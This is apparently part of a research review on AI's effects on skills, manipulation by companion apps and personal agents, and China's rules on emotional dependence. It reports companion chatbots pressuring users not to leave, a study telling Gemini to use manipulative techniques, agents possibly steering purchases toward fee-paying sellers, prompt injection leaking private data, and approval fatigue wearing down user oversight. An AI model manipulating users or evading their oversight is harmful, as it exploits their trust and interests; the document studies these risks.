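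Some tutoring designs seem to leave people better off. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* also describes a 2026 trial with 968 people, in which participants practised responding with empathy while an AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students preparing for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, to human or AI tutors and found equivalent gains. The AI tutors planned the lessons and set the practice problems themselves.

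Early evidence also comes from schools. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), pupils who used an AI tutor wrote better long answers in GCSE science, an exam usually taken at 16 in England, than those who revised as usual. But the tutor's maker paid for the evaluation, some pupils dropped out, and the follow-up was short.

The longer-term evidence comes from observational studies, which did not assign AI use at random. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a study that followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months. After they adopted AI, their homework scores were higher but their closed-book exam scores were lower. According to Contractor and Reyes, the loss was concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest, while AI users who took as long as other students did just as well in exams. *Faster Completion, Less Learning*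 (2026) reports a similar pattern on a commercial mathematics platform, where students spent less time on problems after ChatGPT appeared and learned less from them. Both studies suggest that students learn less when they use AI to cut short their practice.

### Endoscopists on days without AI

For experienced professionals, the danger is losing a skill they already have. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, who had an average of almost 28 years' experience. In late 2021, the centres introduced a system that marks suspected growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. They used it on some days and not on others.

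The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4% of the 648 later ones, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

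The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so it does not establish that using AI caused the fall in detection. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and did nearly twice as many examinations as before. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed. According to Rogelberg (2025), the overall fall surprised Romańczyk, who suspected that over-reliance on AI was partly to blame. The study did not compare different ways of using AI, because the system switched on automatically.

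*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study. A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the AI and 27.2% after its removal. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjusting for which doctor did each examination, the researchers found no real improvement from 31.9% to 36.3%.

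Both studies could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian ones had stopped altogether. Doctors may look less carefully when they are used to having help, and recover when it is gone for good. But the Norwegian trial could also have missed some loss of skill, because the less experienced doctors had about 17 months more practice by the final phase, which should have improved their detection. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial, cites another long colonoscopy study as reassuring, but Pedersen and colleagues point out that practice over that study's three years could also have hidden a decline.

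### Accepting a wrong answer

People can also fail to use a skill they still have. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave people reasoning problems and a chatbot that was sometimes wrong. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, people working alone got about 46% right, while those with the chatbot got 71% right when its answer was correct and about 31% when it was wrong. So for every 100 problems the chatbot got wrong, its answers led people to miss at least 15 that they would have solved alone, or about a third of the problems they could solve without it.

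The 1,372 participants accepted the chatbot's faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time, according to *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*. Access to the chatbot also made them more confident, although Wharton Executive Education (2026) notes that it was wrong about half the time. Paying people for correct answers and telling them how they had done did not eliminate the effect. People who trusted AI more were more likely to accept its mistakes, and those who enjoyed thinking hard were less likely to.

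Professional training gives only partial protection. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45% when what they took to be an AI made wrong suggestions about mammograms. More experienced radiologists resisted the suggestions better but still did badly. In another study it cites, recruiters with a high-quality AI read CVs less carefully and judged them less well than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect. People have good reason to stop checking a reliable assistant, but this makes them less likely to notice when it fails.

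### Why the pair can do worse than its better half

When an AI is better at a task than the person using it, the two together do worse on average than the AI alone. They would match it if the person accepted everything it proposed. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. The pairs outperformed people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, the pairs did worse than the better of the person and the AI by 0.35 standard deviations.

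An earlier analysis by the same researchers in 2024, mostly of older kinds of AI, found much the same. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that in that analysis, when the person was better than the AI, the pair did 0.46 standard deviations better than either alone, but when the AI was better, the pair did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone.

People often cannot tell when an AI is wrong. Suppose an AI answers 90% of questions correctly, a woman working alone answers 70% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. If she always accepts the AI's answer, she gets 90%. If she substitutes her own answer on one question in five, chosen at random, she gets 86%. If she could always tell which answer was right when only one of them was, she would get 97%. Without that ability, she may accept too many wrong answers and also overrule too many right ones. Telling her to trust the AI more,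 or to trust it less, would fix only one of these mistakes.

Pairs did better when the person and the AI divided the work. Vaccaro and colleagues call this finding exploratory, because studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The analysis also relied on AI agents to search for papers and extract data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the combined result matters more as models improve, because the AI will more often be the stronger partner. When it is, average accuracy alone doesn't justify keeping a person in the decision. The reason has to be that she catches particular errors or that the decision is hers to make.

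### When a lost skill matters

People have long handed work to tools and used the effort they saved for something else. Shen and Tamkin give the example of accounting software, which let professionals spend less time on calculations and more on tax strategy. *AI to Learn 2.0* (2026) describes a student who leaves the arithmetic to a tool and concentrates on explaining why an equation applies. On this view, an unaided test can measure the wrong thing, because an accountant will always have her software. Losing a skill matters only if she needs it to check the AI's work or to do the work herself when the AI fails.

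For many skills, getting worse matters little if a machine will always do the work. An adult who has become slightly slower at fractions, for example, has lost little. Liu and colleagues argue that fractions can still be worth learning, because children need them before they can learn algebra. This is a strong argument about schoolchildren, but the people in their experiments were adults.

The reply works less well for the programmers. They fell furthest behind in debugging, the skill needed to check AI-written code. Better models reduce the need for this skill, since one AI can look for another's mistakes. But if the two disagree, someone still has to decide which is right, and a programmer who never learned the library would have little basis for deciding.

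In the Polish centres, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, compared with 28.4% before AI was introduced. The difference was not significant after the researchers adjusted for other factors, and changes in workload and patients also affect the comparison. But the figures give no sign of an overall gain that would make up for any decline when doctors worked without AI.

The effort that AI saves must also go into something useful. The American undergraduates put some of it into reading, whereas the Chinese students who did worst in exams apparently finished their homework sooner. Willingness to keep working at a difficult problem is harder to replace than any single skill, because people need it to learn other skills. If the effect in Liu's reading experiment lasted for months, it would be a more serious loss than some fluency with fractions, but so far nobody has tracked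 it for more than a few minutes.

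## Manipulation by companions and personal agents

The companies behind companion apps and personal agents often earn more when users stay longer or buy something. This gives them a motive to influence users against their own interests, whereas nobody in the skill studies was trying to steer the people who used AI. Closeness might make such influence easier, because the system has personal information about users, they trust it, and it may act on their behalf. The evidence so far suggests that the system's power to act matters more than its information about users or their trust in it.

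### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot as they would to a person. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found farewells in 12% to 23% of conversations across three datasets, and in more than half of the longest conversations. A farewell lets the app detect that a user is about to leave, which is when a company that depends on users' attention has the most reason to keep them.

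To find out how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye, the researchers held 1,200 conversations, 200 with each of six popular apps. In each one, GPT-4o played the user for four casual messages, and the researchers then sent a farewell chosen at random from a list, such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers read each reply and judged whether it used emotional pressure to keep the user from leaving.

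Five of the apps did this, in 37.4% of their replies on average. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth, a wellness companion called Flourish run by a public benefit corporation, never did. Including it would lower the average to 31%.

In about a third of the manipulative replies, the chatbot suggested that the user was leaving too soon. In around a fifth, it implied that her leaving would hurt it, and in another fifth, it pressed her to answer a question. In some, it hinted at something she would miss, such as a selfie it had taken. In others, it described physically holding her back, and in a few, it ignored the goodbye.

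These percentages are shares of farewells, and most conversations end without one. If people say goodbye to these five apps about as often as in the conversations the researchers searched, the pressure would appear in roughly 4% to 9% of all conversations. Heavy users would encounter it more often, since long conversations are more likely to end with a farewell.

The audit also cannot show that any company planned this. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and a character written as a jealous boyfriend may well object when someone leaves. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour comes from developers' instructions, training or something nobody intended. Still, Flourish shows that a companion can let people leave, and the companies could run the same test on their own apps.

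### Why people kept talking

In an experiment with 1,161 American adults, the researchers tested whether such replies work. Each participant chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, said goodbye and received one of six replies taken from or modelled on the audit. Participants could then leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

When the companion replied with a plain goodbye, people stayed for 16 seconds on average. All five manipulative replies kept them longer. The most effective was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing", which kept them for 98 seconds. The paper's figure of up to 14 times more engagement refers to the number of messages, which rose from an average of 0.23 to 3.6. The increase is so large partly because hardly anyone wrote anything after a plain goodbye. The most effective reply kept people about 82 seconds longer than a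 plain goodbye did. If it worked every night for a year, that would add up to more than eight hours, but nobody has tested whether it keeps working.

Participants also rated how they had felt when they read the reply, and the researchers used these ratings to estimate which feelings explained the extra conversation. Anger was associated with more messages and more words after every manipulative reply, but not with more time. People seem to have sent a quick protest and left. One wrote, "You can't stop me." Curiosity explained part of the effect of the "one more thing" reply on messages, words and time. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of it.

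A second experiment, with 1,160 people, compared only the hook with a plain goodbye and gives firmer evidence on enjoyment. People who received the hook rated their curiosity at about 68 out of 100, against 51 for the others, but both groups rated how enjoyable it would be to continue at about 57. The researchers assigned the replies at random, so the hook must have caused the extra curiosity. It is reasonable to infer that this curiosity kept people talking, though those who stayed may have decided afterwards that they must have been curious.

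Politeness also played a part. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people had answered a manipulative reply. In three quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 43% the person was polite about it. One participant reassured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough".

This is closer to manipulation, as defined here, than to ordinary persuasion. The hook gave people no reason to stay that they could evaluate, and most of those who replied to one of the five messages still wanted to leave. Any single case does little harm. A good storyteller also holds something back, and a user who follows up a hint out of curiosity may not mind. The needy and coercive replies are harder to defend because they rely on the user's politeness or provoke her.

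These effects did not require closeness. In the second experiment, the hook worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. Both are too short for a real bond to form, so the result doesn't show how someone would respond to a companion she had confided in for a year. Guilt had no detectable effect on strangers, but it might affect someone with that kind of attachment.

Users' disapproval will probably not remove the most effective tactic. In a final experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 74 out of 100 when the chatbot grabbed the user's arm and 70 when it begged her to stay, compared with 46 for a plain goodbye and 43 for the hook. People recognised the hook as more manipulative than the plain goodbye, but they were no more likely to say they would stop using the app. A company trying to lose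 fewer customers would therefore have a reason to stop its chatbot from grabbing and begging, but not from using the hook.

### Does telling an AI to manipulate make it more persuasive?

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested whether a model could change people's opinions and how they used money. In the study, 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India considered a public policy, a choice between two fictitious investment funds or a choice between two fictitious food supplements.

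A third of the participants read cards that favoured one side. The others discussed the subject with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden instruction to argue for one side. For half of these discussions, the researchers also told the model to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. For the other half, they told it not to deceive anyone or invent facts. Afterwards, participants could back their opinion by, for example, signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

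Talking to the model changed more minds about investments than reading the cards did, and the same was true to a lesser extent for public policy. On investments, it also made people more willing to stake their bonus. It had the least effect on health questions, where the version without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening opinions people already held.

In the policy conversations, the version of the model told to manipulate used at least one manipulative technique in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for the other version. Yet the two were about equally effective on most measures. The instruction to manipulate made the model more effective in only two cases, strengthening more existing opinions about investments and reversing more opinions about supplements.

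Some techniques may have backfired. People changed their minds less often in conversations where the model appealed to guilt or fear, and more often where it disparaged other people or groups. The correlations are weak, and the model may have used guilt with people who were already resisting. But Jessie's plea not to be left alone was also among the least effective of the five manipulative replies.

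An AI can therefore steer people without crude manipulation, at least over a short conversation with a stranger. Akbulut and colleagues cite large experiments on political opinion by Hackenburg and others, published in 2025, in which the number of facts in a model's replies had more effect on persuasion than the model's size or its use of personal details. True and fairly chosen facts inform a person's reasoning, but a model can mislead her by picking only those that suit its hidden aim, as the simulations of truthful but sycophantic chatbots showed. The DeepMind study did not cover companionship or romance.

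### What personal data adds

The pessimistic hypothesis is that intimate knowledge of a person gives an AI leverage over them. To isolate the effect of that knowledge, researchers have to compare how persuasive the same model is when it argues for the same thing with and without information about the person. The results conflict. Akbulut and colleagues report that Matz and others found in 2024 that AI-written messages were significantly more persuasive when they matched the reader's psychological profile. In experiments, Hackenburg found only small gains from personalisation. Some of the difference may be because the two teams defined and produced personalised messages differently.

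Personalizing a political argument plausibly makes it only slightly more persuasive. A good reason to support a policy is usually a good reason for many people, and a model that already has that reason adds little by mentioning the reader's age or temperament. On this evidence, fears that a chatbot could persuade anyone of anything if it had their data look exaggerated.

But an assistant with access to someone's accounts has a different kind of knowledge, which it can use for more than wording an argument. Suppose a woman tells her assistant that she will pay up to $200 for a hotel room that normally costs $150. If the hotel learned her limit, it could ask for $199 and she would accept without any persuasion. Knowing when she is tired, short of money or about to leave can be just as valuable. Experiments that compare persuasive messages do not capture these uses, so the small effects they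 find offer little reassurance about personal agents.

### Dots and Muse in December 2026

Two such agents became widely available in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI introduced Dots in September for subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, which costs at least $100 a month, and added them to the cheaper Plus subscription worldwide on 2 December. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes assistants that take on continuing responsibilities and "find ways to help before you ask". A Dot might notice that an internet bill has gone up and look for a better deal. It might also notice that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, check the shop's price-match policy and, if she approves, start a refund request.

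Dots can sign in to websites through a password manager, according to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026). OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains that the user's settings determine when ChatGPT may read a connected account or act through it. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that Plus and Pro subscribers in the United States can approve a Dot's purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, and that Dots will soon have their own email addresses.

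Meta launched its agent, Muse, in the United States on 8 September. Each user's Muse has its own virtual computer and browser in Meta's cloud. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says the agent can send email, book travel, fill in forms and negotiate for the user, and keeps working after she closes the app. It remembers details she mentioned only once and makes suggestions she did not ask for. For example, it might turn a recipe video she saved on Instagram into a shopping list.

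A separate system called Sentinel checks whatever Muse tries to do online and can allow it, block it or ask the user. Muse asks before it sends an email or buys something. It also keeps a full record of what it has done and plans to do, which the user can read.

The two companies earn money from these agents differently. OpenAI includes Dots in paid subscriptions, so it earns the same from a subscriber whichever hotel she books. Meta sells Muse subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month, but its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, told Axios that the free version should be enough for the vast majority of users (*Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026). Meta therefore needs another way to earn money from most of them.

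On 21 October, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). He expects Muse to bring in more revenue per user than Meta's apps do (Bell, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*).

Muse has no advertising, and Meta says that it does not share users' conversations with its advertising systems. This is a stronger promise than the company made for its older assistant, Meta AI. Fortune (2025) described a change in 2025 as the first large step towards making chats with that assistant part of Meta's advertising business. But the promise about Muse does not remove the incentive created by Meta's planned fee on sales. Meta would earn money when a user buys a coat through Muse, but not when Muse reminds her that she already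 has several. The fee would therefore give Meta a reason to let Muse favour the businesses that pay it, though this is not evidence that Muse does so.

### Steering without persuading

An agent can influence people's choices without changing their minds, by deciding which options they see. Suppose a woman asks her agent for a hotel near a conference, and 40 hotels fit her request. The agent shows her three, describes each one accurately, and she picks the one she likes best. She has reasoned well about those three, but the agent ruled out the other 37. If it left out the ten cheapest, she would probably never find out.

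Requiring her approval for purchases protects her from some abuses. Muse uses Stripe's payment service, and at shops that do not accept the service directly, Stripe issues the agent a single-use card that works only for the purchase she has approved. This stops the agent from buying something she never agreed to, but she may still approve a purchase without knowing that the same thing was cheaper elsewhere. A record of the agent's actions would not show this either, unless it also listed the options the agent rejected and why.

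Defaults give the agent more influence, because it acts unless she objects. If she lets it reorder household goods, she may stop comparing prices. Suppose it makes 200 purchases a year at about $30 each and consistently chooses sellers who charge 5% more than the cheapest good alternative. She loses about $1.50 per purchase, which is too little to notice, but about $300 over the year.

The best evidence that people accept an agent's defaults comes from Anthropic's trial with professional analysts, who usually accepted the option their agent favoured. The agent only had to make the first proposal, and did not need to know anything about the analysts or have any bond with them. People may look harder at such proposals when they are spending money.

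Whether such steering counts as manipulation depends largely on what the user knows. Shoppers understand that a supermarket puts some brands at eye level because it profits from them, and they can look at the lower shelves. But if a user believes her agent picked the three best hotels for her when it picked three that pay a fee, she is reasoning from a false premise that benefits someone else. *Understanding Cognition-Induced Risks in Agentic AI Systems* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that AI's influence on people's judgement can build up through everyday use without explicit manipulation, which makes it hard to regulate.

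### How supervision wears out

The makers of both agents rely on the user to approve important actions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the way companies now build agents undermines the user's ability to do this. She has to supervise the agent while pursuing her own goal, and it produces plans and intermediate steps faster than she can read them. After enough requests for permission, she stops paying close attention to what she is approving, which is known as approval fatigue.

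She also sees the agent's proposal before she has formed a view of her own, which makes her more likely to agree with it. Her knowledge of the task also fades the longer the agent does it for her. After two years of not booking her own travel, she may no longer know what a fair price is. Mitchell and colleagues trace this problem to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "irony of automation", which is that operators become less prepared to step in when a system fails as the system becomes more capable.

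They add that poor supervision may also affect the agent's training, because developers who treat approval as a sign of good work will reward the agent for proposals that people approved without checking.

The paper argues a position and reports no new experiment. Much of its evidence on agents comes from programmers supervising long, technical work, and a thousand lines of code are far harder to check than a request to buy a train ticket. Still, Meta took the problem with approvals seriously enough to design Muse around it. Its executives told Axios that people who must approve every small action may start approving by reflex. Muse therefore asks about sensitive actions and goes ahead with lower-risk ones that the user has already authorised.

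That is probably better than constant interruptions, but it moves the problem to small, routine actions. These get the least attention, and a slight bias towards sellers who pay the company would be hardest to see there. Users could not solve this just by being more careful, because only the company has the information about fees and rejected options.

### An agent that takes the user's side

People already face a good deal of manipulation without an agent. De Freitas and colleagues describe websites whose opt-out buttons read "No, I like paying full price", and services that let people delete an account only from a desktop computer. These tactics depend on embarrassment, impatience and limited time. An agent would not be embarrassed by the button, and it could complete a tedious cancellation for the user. It could also read the contract, remember last year's price and compare 40 hotels when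 the user would have compared four.

On this view, closeness makes the agent useful. One that has her bills can notice an overcharge, and one with a record of her habits could point out that a companion app has delayed her bedtime five nights in a row. Sellers already have data and software, so refusing to use an agent may leave her more exposed to manipulation. The argument is good, and the bill and price-match examples show that such help is technically possible. But the examples come from the companies' own announcements, which do not show how much users save overall or whether they make better decisions.

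Businesses can also resist automated agents. Resy, a restaurant booking service, has said it will delete the accounts of people who use them, Axios reports. Others may attack the agent itself. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or an email, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Wang and colleagues cite a large prompt injection attack on the agent system OpenClaw that could make agents reveal private information. Resisting flattery does not protect a user if a seller can manipulate her agent directly, and an agent with access to her accounts can give away more than a chatbot can.

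For an agent to be loyal to its user, its maker's income would first have to be independent of which option she chooses. A subscription comes closer to this than a sales fee, although it still gives the maker a reason to keep her subscribed. If a company charges sellers, it could prevent the fees from influencing the agent's recommendations and show the user what it stands to earn. The agent would also have to hide her price limit and weaknesses from sellers, and tell her which good options it left out.

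The agent would also sometimes have to disagree with its user. An agent that praises every purchase may be useless to someone trying to save money. But putting her considered goals ahead of her impulses is difficult, because the agent has to decide which is which. If it blocks a purchase she really wants, it has overruled her while trying to be loyal. It is safer for her to set the limits in advance and be free to change them. She should also be able to take her records with her if she stops using the agent.

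An agent's loyalty to its user does not protect other people. Meta advertises that Muse can help people sell a car for more money, which comes from the buyer. Claude has written manipulative messages that some users then sent to people they were attracted to. An agent that defends its user against manipulation could use the same skills to manipulate others for the user's benefit, so it would need limits on what it does to them.

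Users cannot easily check any of this themselves, because each sees only her own results. An outside tester could send an agent hundreds of identical requests, change only the fee a seller pays, and see whether the recommendations change. The tester would need the company's cooperation to vary the fees, or at least a list of which sellers pay them.

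## China's rules against emotional dependence, and how other laws compare

Laws on chatbots mostly target specific harms, such as encouraging suicide. China's interim measures on human-like AI interaction services, in force since 15 July 2026, also target emotional dependence itself, in users of any age. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and four other government bodies issued them in April. The law firm City-Yuwa (シティユーワ法律事務所) translated all 32 articles into Japanese in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

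### What the measures require

The measures apply to services offered to the public in China that imitate a person's personality, way of thinking and style of communication, and that provide sustained emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, and education and research tools, as long as these don't involve sustained emotional interaction.

The final text covers only "sustained" emotional interaction, while the draft that the regulator, 国家互联网信息办公室 (2025), put out for comment in December covered emotional interaction of any kind. Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that the draft might apply to companions alone or to virtually all chatbots. Under the final text, an agent that books flights and pays bills is exempt unless it also provides sustained emotional interaction. A writing assistant that gradually becomes a confidant is harder to classify,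 as Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* points out.

Article 10 forbids providers from making it a goal of their service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. Article 8 bans manipulating users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests, and catering to them so excessively that it induces dependence and damages their real relationships. Read literally, the ban on excessive catering might require proof that a user's relationships suffered, which would be hard to get. Article 10 requires no such proof, but a regulator would have to show that the company had one of the forbidden goals.

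During use, providers must tell users that they are dealing with an AI. After every two hours of continuous use, they must remind the user how long she has been on. If they detect signs of excessive dependence, they must show a prominent notice, such as a pop-up, that an AI is producing the content. When a user is in extreme distress, the service must respond with calming messages and encourage her to seek help. If she shows clear signs of suicide or self-harm, or faces a serious financial loss, the provider must step in and contact her guardian or emergency contact.

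Article 19 would outlaw the farewell tactics that De Freitas and colleagues found in five companion apps. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep her there. She can ask by keyword, by voice or by closing a window.

Users can copy and delete their chat histories. Providers need a user's separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information in her chats, and her clear consent to give the chats to anyone else, unless another law allows it. A sale like Character.AI's would therefore raise a question of consent that its privacy policy alone did not settle.

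The measures ban virtual partners and virtual relatives for minors. Children under 14 need a parent's consent to use other human-like services. Providers must identify minors and switch them to a special mode that lets guardians receive safety alerts, block characters and limit spending.

The fines are small, with a maximum of 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) where someone's life or health has suffered, though heavier penalties in other laws take precedence. Regulators can also suspend a service, and app stores must act against apps that break the rules, for example by refusing to list them, showing a warning or removing them. Services with at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users must submit a safety assessment.

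### The largest apps close their companions

The three biggest chatbot makers moved to shut down custom agents before they knew how strictly regulators would interpret these rules. These agents were characters that users had designed, many of them as partners, friends or dead relatives. Tencent switched off the custom agents in Yuanbao on 30 June. ByteDance announced on 3 July that it would do the same in Doubao, which had 382 million monthly users in June, on 15 July, and Alibaba closed Qwen's agents on the same day.

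The measures did not require this for adults. The Star's *Beijing edict leaves Chinese with virtual lovers heartbroken* (2026), a Bloomberg story, attributes the decision partly to the difficulty of supervising so many characters. Users had created more than eight million on Doubao by 2024. 南都N视频's *拟人化互动服务之变* (2026), a Southern Metropolis Daily investigation, quotes the legal scholar Zhang Linghan as saying that platforms could not check each one and shut off access to be safe. The risk was real, since regulators in Shanghai had already had 14,000 agents removed.

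Many users grieved much as Replika's had. Yan Yongqi, a 19-year-old student who had exchanged 280,000 messages with her virtual boyfriend, told Bloomberg the news was like learning the date of her lover's death. Doubao gave people until 15 October to move their characters to Maoxiang, another ByteDance app, but some found that the copies were not the same. Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* describes a user surnamed Chen, who had modelled an agent on her former boyfriend and come to prefer it to her memories of him. The closure did not end what she called an addiction. She transferred her data and then paid to rebuild the agent on a third platform.

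Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) notes that other platforms reported an influx of users from Doubao and Qwen. The rules therefore moved some people from general assistants to specialised companion apps, which may depend more on keeping them attached. At least one user, 21-year-old Lumi Yu, told Bloomberg that she would take up hobbies instead, because a platform could always change or face a crackdown.

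Compliance among the smaller apps was uneven. *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界* (钟, 2026) reported in August that EVE, MoMood and others now required adults to give a name, an identity number and an emergency contact, and that some apps locked minors out from ten at night until six in the morning. But Southern Metropolis Daily reporters found that the app Miaowu still offered sexualised characters after 15 July, including one presented as a 16-year-old girl. On 20 July, regulators announced a four-month child protection campaign whose targets included such characters, according to *AI伴侣乱象调查续* (彭, 2026).

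Just Security found that Maoxiang said in its privacy policy only that it "may" verify a user's age, and children can register with an adult's identity number. All this evidence is about what apps did. Showing whether people became less dependent would require surveys of the same users before and after July.

### Detecting dependence means watching for it

To warn dependent users, a provider must first identify them by tracking how long they talk, what mood they are in, and perhaps whether they have stopped mentioning friends. The same articles of the measures require providers both to do this and to protect users' privacy. Real-name registration adds to the privacy problem because it links what users confide to their legal identities.

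The rules also set no numerical threshold for when a service induces addiction or when a user's distress calls for a human to step in. Nobody else has defined one either, and Zhang Linghan considers this the hardest part of applying the rules. Definitions used elsewhere are broad. In a survey by Tencent's research institute, more than 70% of young internet users said they had experienced dependence on AI at some point, while about 23% relied on it regularly. A platform that counted everyone who had ever experienced dependence would be warning most of its young users.

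Even a good detector would wrongly flag many users if dependence is uncommon. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 users are dependent, and the detector spots 18 of them but also flags 5% of the others. Of the 67 people it flagged, 49 would not be dependent. An unnecessary pop-up does little damage, but a mistaken call to an emergency contact could reveal something the user had told no one. Users who expect such a call may also stop mentioning suicidal thoughts to the chatbot.

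A company could also use these records to exploit its users, because the people who find it hardest to leave are also the easiest to sell to. The measures restrict training on these data and sharing them, but they have no specific rule against using a dependence score within the service, for instance to decide when to make a user an offer. The general ban on manipulation might cover this use, but a regulator would have to be able to detect it.

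Companies could reduce the conflict by collecting less data. Hours of use and repeated failed attempts to leave can indicate dependence without anyone analyzing what a person confides, and a phone could compute both without sending them to the company. These signals would miss some people. Suicidal users need a different approach because the warning signs are in what they say.

The legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the measures because they identify vulnerable groups by a single standard, and propose taking mental state into account. A severely depressed 30-year-old may well need more protection than a cheerful 70-year-old. But a company would have to know users' mental states to adjust its protection to them, which might require even more monitoring.

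The measures also give the state some control over what companions tell people. Article 8 forbids emotional manipulation, but also content that goes against "core socialist values". When a user talks through her opinions with a companion every night, the state is therefore another outside party with control over the AI's replies.

### California, New York and the European Union

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 243 in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. According to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis, it covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, with some exemptions. Operators must say that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a protocol to keep it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind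 the user to take a break every three hours, and must make reasonable efforts to keep sexually explicit material from the user.

The people harmed enforce the law by suing for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The Daily Journal notes that the law has no civil penalties, and that operators must report every year from July 2027 on how often they referred users to crisis services. Those reports won't show how many users a chatbot failed.

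New York's law, S-3008C, took effect in November 2025 and defines companions similarly. Operators must try to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. They must also tell all users, including adults, that the companion is not human, at the start of a conversation and every three hours in a long one. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

Neither law has yet produced a well-known enforcement case. At the federal level, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies in September 2025 to explain how they evaluate the safety of their AI companions. According to Just Security, that inquiry had led to no rule, settlement or enforcement action nearly a year later.

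The European Union's AI Act has no separate category for AI companions. Since February 2025 it has banned anyone from supplying or using AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts someone's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A related ban protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability, or social or economic situation. National authorities enforce both bans, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

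The bans have not led to a well-known penalty against a companion app either. Italy fined Replika's maker €5 million in 2025, but under data protection law.

The laws differ in how they treat an AI companion that answers a goodbye with "one more thing". China's measures forbid this reply if it keeps the user from leaving. In the EU, a regulator would have to show significant harm, which is difficult when each delay is short. SB 243 and the New York law do not address the tactic. Oregon and Washington have passed laws, effective in January 2027, that forbid some manipulative tactics, including messages that simulate abandonment, but only towards minors.

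### Do limits cut lonely people off?

Some users had few other people to turn to. Song Wenxin, a 22-year-old designer, told Fu (2026), in *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations*, that she knew nobody her own age when she moved to Chengdu for her first job, "and AI did the work". A student in Hebei with few friends at school said that her agent acted as her psychologist late at night. Zhang (2026), in *China’s crackdown on AI companions won’t fill the emotional void*, argues that policymakers should look for ways to support such people instead of only addressing misuse superficially.

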